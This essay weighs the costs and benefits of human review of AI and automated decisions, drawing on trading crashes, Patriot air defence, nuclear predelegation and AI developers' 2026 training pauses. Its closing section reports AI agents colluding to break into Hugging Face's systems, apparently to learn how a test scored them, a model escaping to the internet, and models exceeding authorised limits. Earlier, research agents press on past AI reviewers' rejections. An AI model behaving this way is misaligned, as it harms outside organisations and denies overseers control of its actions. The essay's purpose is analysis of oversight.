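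Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers. But the failures were clear, and accepting either paper would have been a mistake.

A bad research result usually wastes time instead of destroying resources, which makes the break-even rule simpler. If a mistake has probability *p* and would waste time *w*, and review takes time *d*, growth affects the wasted time and the review delay equally. The doubling time therefore cancels, and review saves time on average when *pw* > *d*. Suppose a developer takes two days to review each six-day project, and without review would spend another six days building on a worthless one. Review saves time if more than a third of the projects are worthless. With agents that fail as often as these did, it would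 easily do so.

However, human review may not have been necessary to catch these failures. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, and none of those reviews recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The reviews raised many of the same objections as the researchers did, but the agents added caveats and continued. A rule that stopped any project its AI reviewer rejected would have stopped both projects without waiting for a person. It might also have stopped good projects, since a reviewer that never accepts anything doesn't distinguish good work from bad. Only the problems that people catch and the AI's own checks miss can justify the delay of human review.

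### Improving a proposal and vetoing it

Most of these experiments measured whether people improve work on average, but the Reviewing group needs to know whether people can stop a disastrous action. That is a different skill, because a reviewer only has to notice that something is badly wrong to veto a purchase plan, but must know more than the AI about at least some part of the plan to improve it.

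A reviewer who can only veto also has fewer ways to do harm. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model by Zhong in which each member of a decision-making chain, human or machine, may correct an error or introduce a new one. The chain works best when those with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors decide last. According to the review, people can be expected to decide last, given the current state of AI. By this rule, Merali's participants should not have decided last when they worked with the strongest models, because they introduced more faults than they removed. But they could rewrite anything. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse can't spoil a good plan by editing it, and can add an error only by refusing a plan that should have gone ahead.

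Refusing good proposals can cancel much of the benefit of review. Suppose one proposal in a hundred would halve the group's resources, and each of the others would add 5%. If resources double every year, reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful proposals and never refuse a good one are worth a wait of nearly three days. If they also refuse one good proposal in twenty, they are worth a wait of only about a day and a half.

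Average scores are a poor measure of how often people catch disasters. Agarwal and colleagues paid the same 35 cents for every correct answer, and no statement in their database could bankrupt anyone. In Merali's trial, a reviewer who made every report slightly duller but caught the one that would have ruined the client would have looked like a bad reviewer. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled have the same limitation, because they measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in some settings people have to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because the AI doesn't share human values. In those settings, it may be enough for people working with AI to beat people alone.

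Agarwal and colleagues' method can be adapted to unequal stakes. In their experiment, the AI should hand a statement to a human when its estimate lies between 33% and 69%. The range is different for a purchase that might halve a group's resources. If those resources double every year, review takes a week and reviewers catch half of the disasters, the AI should ask for review whenever it puts the chance of disaster above 3.8%. It would therefore ask about many proposals that it thinks are probably fine.

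This works only if the AI's estimates are accurate. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust their AI's estimates using almost 42,000 statements with known answers. No record that large exists for power station purchases, and there is none at all for a disaster that has never happened. The damage AI agents did in 2026 shows that harmful actions occur, but not what share of an AI's decisions they make up. If the AI is confident but wrong, it won't refer the case to a person, so people will see the mistake only if they also review the cases where it is confident.

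People are most likely to have an advantage over a confident AI when it is mistaken about what they want. Unlike a factual question, whether a group wants to own a building full of asbestos can be settled only by the group. Even an aligned AI can misjudge what the group wants, and people who are worse than the AI at finance and engineering may notice the mistake at once. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that adding a person helps where that person is the better judge. None of these experiments measured how often people catch an AI that has misunderstood its own users.

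## Trading and air defence, where machines already decide faster than people

Financial traders and missile defence crews work in fields where speed decides who wins, and they have had decades to give up human approval. The first trader to react often takes the whole profit, and a crew that reacts too late may not survive. In both fields, people stopped approving some actions long ago but still approve others. If a Delegating group always beat a Reviewing group, they would have stopped approving all of them.

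### Seven milliseconds

Investors can bet on the 500 large companies in the S&P 500 index by buying a futures contract called ES, which trades in Chicago, or shares in a fund called SPY, which trade around New York. Both follow the same index, so their prices should move together. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compared the two prices using records accurate to the millisecond and found that they don't move together over intervals that short. When ES rises, SPY takes a moment to catch up, and a computer that buys SPY and sells ES in that moment makes an almost riskless profit.

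The median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, which summarises the paper. People need about 200 milliseconds to react to a light coming on, so even in 2005 nobody could have caught the typical opportunity by hand. Trading firms kept spending to outpace one another's machines. Budish and colleagues describe a new cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

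Trading opportunities got shorter, but the profit in each stayed about the same. Faster machines changed who collected the money but not the total. A trader who arrives second gets nothing, even if only a millisecond late. Delay is therefore more harmful here than in the growth formulas, where a late investment still earns a return.

People who traded by hand lost nearly all of this business. CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchanges, closed most of its trading pits in July 2015, when trades made by shouting had fallen to about 1% of its futures volume. Instead of approving each trade, people now authorise trading in advance by choosing which markets their programs trade in and how much money the programs may risk. They also still decide when to switch the programs off.

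Investors who decide slowly have lost much less. A pension fund that spends a month deciding whether to own shares in a railway isn't competing for a seven-millisecond opportunity. But it does pay a little for the race, because traders post slightly worse prices to cover the risk that a faster machine will accept a price before they can update it. Budish later measured this on the London Stock Exchange with Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill. Races there typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and cost investors roughly 0.005% of the value traded, or £50 on a trade of £1 million. They estimated the total at stake in the world's share markets at around $5 billion a year. A few fast firms profit well from these races, but this hasn't given them control of the companies whose shares they trade.

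### A $4 billion sale in twenty minutes

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, traced this "flash crash" to one large sale. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm's trader could have sold the contracts as a single block, given the sale to a broker or managed it personally. The trader instead used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in about twenty minutes.

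The regulators could compare this sale with an earlier one of similar size by the same firm. People had handled part of the earlier sale, alongside programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. Delegating the sale made it about fifteen times faster, but the firm had little use for the extra speed because no rival was trying to make the same sale first.

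Tying sales to volume also created a feedback loop. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, adds in his statement *Crash Cart* that traders who exploit price differences carried the disruption into other markets within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier.

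In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma (2010) criticises the regulators' account for offering impressive graphs but few convincing explanations. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders on the day of the crash. But whatever else contributed, the program kept selling while the price collapsed, whereas a person watching the screen probably would have stopped.

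A five-second pause helped to end the fall. The Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the contract when it detected that the next orders would move the price too far. The pause gave new orders time to arrive, though it was too short for anyone to review a $4 billion sale. Buyers returned after the pause, and the price began to recover.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had left an obsolete function in the program that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on the program's servers but missed one. The SEC found that Knight had not asked a second technician to check the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, the old function started running on the missed server. It didn't register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

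In 45 minutes, Knight Capital's program turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Outside investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

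Knight's staff could have stopped the error. According to the SEC, the firm's systems had sent them 97 automatic emails mentioning it before trading began, and nobody acted on them. A sensible remedy would have been to have a second person check the installation, which would have delayed one rare change by perhaps an hour while the market was still closed. Approving every order by hand would have ended Knight's business.

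Knight could also have set limits in advance. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that brokers must have controls that deal with duplicate orders and orders above preset credit and capital limits. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* lists among Knight's failures that it had not connected the account where the unwanted shares were piling up to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure. Such a control authorises orders in advance, so it would not have delayed any order within the limit.

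### Circuit breakers, speed bumps and batch auctions

Exchanges can also slow every trader at once, so no firm loses business by being the only cautious one. The bluntest method is a circuit breaker, which stops trading when prices move past a limit. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts share trading for fifteen minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and an industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

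China had a worse experience in January 2016, when new rules stopped trading for fifteen minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rules. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes. Because the two limits were so close together, the first halt may have made prices reach the second limit sooner.

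Speed bumps delay orders by a fixed or random amount. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay lets the exchange update certain prices that follow the wider market, so faster traders can't exploit stale ones. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a delay of a few milliseconds in 2015 but exempted some traders who posted prices. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that the exempt traders gained while costs rose on other exchanges, but Anderson and colleagues, in a Bank of Canada working paper, found no effect on trading costs across the market.

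Budish and colleagues prefer batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short period, such as 100 milliseconds, and then matches them all at a single price. Suppose one trader is a tenth of a millisecond faster than another. In continuous trading, the faster trader's order always arrives first when both react to the same news. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the advantage matters only when news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, about one time in a thousand. Otherwise both orders reach the same auction, and the one offering the better price wins.

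Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) also argued in a letter to the CFTC that batching would let traders buy and sell larger amounts without moving the price, which should make small flash crashes less likely. The case for batching rests largely on theory. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges also have little reason to end the race for speed, because they sell fast connections to the traders in it.

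Speed bumps and batch auctions protect slower machines, since a tenth of a second is too short for a person to think. Only the longer circuit breakers give people time to confer.

### Why missile defences fire by themselves

A short-range ballistic missile can reach its target within minutes. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow 10 to 60 seconds to identify an aircraft and another 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load data into its missile. Several attackers at once would leave less time for each.

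Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it won't fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator has very little time to do so. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked with the system for over 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much easier to make.

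When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because they couldn't engage Iraq's ballistic missiles manually. The Army left the war confident in the system, then cut crew training and experience. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley had warned of this in writing in 1992, but the warning went unheeded.

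In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, automatic defence worked well against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas they defended, and that none caused damage. But Patriot units also killed three aircrew when they shot down a British Tornado, after classifying it as a missile that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F-18, after reporting a ballistic missile that didn't exist.

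Friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so these two mistakes amounted to roughly one in every 20,000. But real targets were so rare that the mistakes made up two of the eleven Patriot engagements by American units, or 18%. The board concluded that automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions, and recommended more control by operators.

### The second look

After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add human approval without leaving automatic mode. They kept the launchers on standby, so Patriot could track a target but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. When the false missile appeared on the screens, an officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare. He had forgotten, or didn't know, that the system was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher became available. The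 interceptor searched for the missile, found none, and hit the F-18.

The Air Force then required its own authorisation for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. This is the clearest case of people taking approval back from a machine, and it could have done great harm. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could obtain permission, so the rule effectively "took Patriot out of the fight". The coalition was lucky that no more missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017. Hawley reported that year that crews had learned to question the system's classifications, but that their training was still too short.

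In Hawley's view, a person at the controls isn't enough, because a poorly trained crew leaves an automated system "de facto" fully automated. People can also make the fatal decision themselves. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the Patriot cases alongside three in which people decided to fire and shot down airliners, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

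In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames much of this on choices made years before any battle. He argues that when military buyers and contractors hear from operators only at the end of development, they produce systems with confusing displays and hidden faults. In 1991, clock drift during long use caused a Patriot system to miss a missile that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Although specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, they had not treated it as urgent. Earlier attention to the software might have saved those soldiers, but a slower decision to fire would not have.

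### Permission to use nuclear weapons in advance

Human approval can fail because the person who must give it is dead or out of reach. In the 1950s, American planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack would kill the president or cut his communications before he could order a response. Declassified documents show that in 1957 President Eisenhower approved an advance authorisation for commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult him or no way to reach him. Detailed instructions followed in 1959. One purpose was air defence, since some American interceptors carried nuclear weapons to destroy bombers.

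Eisenhower set the conditions under which commanders could use nuclear weapons but gave up approval of each use. This protected the ability to retaliate, at the risk that a commander would misjudge the situation. In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy and Johnson nevertheless kept forms of the arrangement, and no commander ever used this authority.

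Engineers later made it safer to wait. From the early 1960s, electronic locks prevented crews in Europe from arming some weapons without a code. Submarines helped even more. Missiles hidden at sea could survive a first attack and be launched afterwards, so a country had less need to delegate the decision to retaliate.

### Human judgment in current American policy

The United States doesn't require a person to approve every shot by an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets. A person may select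 the target, supervise a machine that selects it, or do neither.

The directive generally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot has an automatic mode for much the same reason. In both cases, people exercise judgment mainly when they design the weapon and set the conditions for using it.

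CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year thereafter. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how he would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement.

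Congress may restrict how far the Pentagon can go. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the "appropriate levels" requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Officials could then no longer drop the phrase, though they could still argue about what it means. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people already use the main terms interchangeably, which can cause dangerous oversights when the military deploys autonomous weapons.

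The Pentagon is trying to speed up the approvals needed before a weapon reaches a battlefield. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September says commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must reuse safety reviews and test results that another part of government has already accepted, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days. If an official hasn't answered a request within 30 days, the applicant must tell the secretary's office. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November.

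The memo removes review delays from buying and fielding these systems but leaves the rules for operating them unchanged, so anyone who had the power to approve a shot still has it. Hegseth also wants a separate command for autonomous warfare. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, in the National Law Review, describes an order of 30 September to prepare a path to one by October 2027, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported further deadlines in December. If autonomous forces fight one another, the pressure for speed may spread from intercepting missiles to many other decisions.

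### From single shots to strategy

The price of keeping people involved varied with what they approved.

| Who decided | What people approved | What they lost | What limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders racing by hand | Every trade | Nearly all of that business | Nothing, since the first to act took the profit |
| Slow investors in London | Every investment | About 0.005% of the value traded | They were not after the same profits |
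| Knight Capital | The program, with no second check | $460 million and its independence | Outside investors |
| Patriot units after the F-18 | Every shot | Much of their ability to stop ballistic missiles | Iraq fired no more |
| Presidents who authorised nuclear use in advance | The conditions for use | Control over the final decision | No commander used the authority |

Competition removed human approval of individual actions where a person could not act in time. People still choose the investments, limits and rules of engagement, and a firm can ruin itself by checking too little at that level, as Knight did. The cases therefore count against the idea that careful groups must give up all review to survive, but they give much less reason to think a group can survive if it insists on approving each action.

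Trading and air defence decisions are also easier than most of what the Reviewing group has to decide. A trading program makes the same kind of choice millions of times, and an air defence system applies the same few criteria to everything it tracks. People can write rules for such choices, test them on past cases and measure how often they fail. Even then, Patriot's rules failed in conditions its designers hadn't planned for. A decision to merge with a rival or enter a new industry has fewer precedents, and the person who sets the rule may not foresee the case that matters.

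One advantage of strategic decisions is that they usually leave more time for review. A week of review matters little in a merger that takes months, unless a rival can buy the same company first. But people's work takes up much of those months, and AI could shorten it.

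## AI developers that slowed themselves in 2026

AI companies make strategic decisions in a hurry because each wants to train and release its next model before its competitors. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of this work for weeks at a time. They spent most of those weeks on security engineering, so little of the delay was human review in the strict sense. A rival could skip security engineering just as it could skip review, so 2026 is a rough test of how much a careful developer loses.

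### The pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its promise to stop training powerful models if they outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It did so in a revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Without such a lead, a company that pauses may lose its place to a rival.

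Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a techtrenches.dev essay sceptical of the company, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6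 Astra, its next flagship model, because Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Astra came out on 3 September.

Anthropic also stopped some training that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents with its own agents. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, which covered its higher-risk reinforcement learning.

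OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

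On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest and longest training delay. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the finished model from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

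### What the incidents cost

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A separate report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

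Nobody at OpenAI had approved any of this. The company had concentrated its automatic monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. It has since extended the coverage. The new system alerts staff to any likely breach of a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

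The direct cost was small. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for its investigation. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Anthropic's models had also broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that Anthropic disclosed a further case in September.

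The loss of time was more serious. Suppose a check before the July test would have taken one day, and OpenAI lost the two weeks of its first pause to the attack. By the rule for mistakes that waste time, the check was worth making if it had more than a one in fourteen chance of preventing the attack. That slightly overstates the case for the check, because OpenAI would have needed some of the new protections for Astra anyway.

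Pausing once also did not solve the problem, as another model reached the internet about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. In tests that OpenAI published on 1 September, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems when it faced a very hard task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56% of cases. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but less than a month later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model strayed outside its limits. If each new model has similar problems, developers that take them seriously will have to pause repeatedly.

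Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that damage would fall on people outside the company that lost control, so a developer that counts only its own losses will wait less than it should.

### What the delays cost

To apply the formula for a single delay, one needs a growth rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months. A developer that stopped everything for two weeks would end up with 2^(−14/122), or 92%, of the capability it would otherwise have had. The same calculation for the other delays gives:

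| What the developer held back | How long | Shortfall if all progress had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | 2 weeks | 8% |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | 39 days, if counted from 20 July | 20% |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models in September | 11 days | 6% |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 21% |

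The true shortfalls are probably much smaller, because only part of the work stopped. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs, other research and customer products during its first pause. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing through its delay, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it. But Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, which could slow it for longer than six weeks.

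OpenAI also uses computing power for monitoring, which continues after the pauses end. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. If the total computing budget is fixed, that leaves about 83% for the models' own work.

Neither company's revenue shows an obvious penalty. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Its growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when it paused some training. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weaker quarter on customers' dislike of several Claude models, worries about how long Anthropic keeps data, and strong competition from Astra. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in summer.

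OpenAI paused in the same quarter and seems to have grown faster. The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put its annualized revenue above $40 billion in mid-August. By late September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put it at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September may explain some of the rise. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far. Much of that run presumably took place before the pause.

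Delays in training take months to affect sales, while holding back a finished product, as Anthropic did with Mythos, reduces them immediately. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Customers were paying for training the company had already finished. If the current delay runs past January, the effect on revenue might not appear until the second half of 2027, according to a forecast cited by UA.News.

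The lead in capability changed too often for the pauses to stand out. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra joint first on its intelligence index on 7 September, with 53 points each (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November and that people had responded very well to Google's Gemini Neon. If Astra 6.2 replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's customers waited less than two extra months for an upgrade.

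Both leading companies also paused at about the same time, so neither had much chance to use the other's pause to pull ahead. A true test would compare a company that paused with a similar one that didn't over several years. The developers of open models, which anyone can download, come closer to being the company that didn't pause. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If open-model developers kept their pace while Anthropic lost a full six weeks, Anthropic's lead over them would shrink by about a third.

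### Whether Anthropic's delay was real

The essay at techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the run begin. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October. The essay accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because false statements to investors carry legal risk, but objects that the company alone decides when it is safe to continue. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes suggests that Anthropic may have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to a later stage of training, as it would have done anyway.

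The definition of delay used for the Reviewing group depends on when the run could have started without the extra safety work. If Anthropic lacked the computing power until January, the safety work postponed nothing. That may be the case, since Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX and expects to have all of it by December. But nothing shows that the new model needs that capacity, and Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that it saw the delay as a real disadvantage.

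Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 16% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to UA.News. The company was joining a major index, so index funds had to buy its shares that day, which makes the rise weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay.

The 14-day wait may matter more in the end, because Anthropic would repeat it after every frontier model. Three waits would add up to six weeks. It is also the closest thing here to a review delay, since the model is finished and researchers could start using it at once. If Anthropic trained a frontier model every four months, each doubled its capability, and the wait delayed the whole next cycle, it would progress at 90% of the rate of a rival that didn't wait. If the two started level, Anthropic would have 33% of their combined capability after the rival's tenth doubling, a little over three years later.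 This disadvantage is again an upper bound, because Anthropic's older models could continue to help with the research during each wait.

### The dispute over slowing down

In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced.

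OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training within weeks of the other that summer, apparently without an agreement. These pauses don't fit that game very well, because neither company would have stopped if racing had been its best choice whatever the other did. Their own agents had just broken into other organisations' systems, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, so stopping was partly in each company's own interest. The game fits better when the danger falls mainly on everyone else.

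In a September essay, Amodei argued for a slower pace across the industry. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. Models are now capable enough to study, and since about the summer they have also been speeding up the development of their successors. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that developers could slow down together without sacrificing commercial advantage.

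The single-delay formula supports that last claim if everyone waits equally, but it also shows why no company would want to wait that long alone. If capability doubles every four months, a developer that stopped for a year while its rivals continued would end up with an eighth of their capability, and one that stopped for two years would have a sixty-fourth. A six-week pause would leave a developer much closer to its rivals.

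Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). He had said in July that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for AI's new abilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

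ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. On this view, each company can judge its own models and delay them when necessary. Anthropic's autumn delay lends this view some support, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. The summer pauses support it less, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training only after their agents had done harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also disagrees with the calls for a slowdown, though UA.News notes that his company sells the chips that AI developers train on.

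Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also thinks a leading company can push others to adopt its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to stay in front encourages others to race too. He notes that Amodei admits a company can still set an example from second place.

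Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard it is to keep up with rivals and still leave enough time for review. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also admits that, if the plan succeeds, new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

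RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does, dropping out of the race would make things worse. But a short delay may reduce Anthropic's chance of leading without eliminating it. If that chance fell from 50% to 40%, the delay would still be worthwhile as long as the extra safety work raised the 80% to more than 85%.

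In its own reply on 30 November, OpenAI warned that without common safety rules, careful companies would lose to reckless ones. It also said that it would rather give up on superintelligence than sacrifice human control to build it, according to UA.News. Neither company has yet had to make that choice, because none of their pauses in 2026 put either one far behind.

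## Approving the goal once and leaving the means to AI

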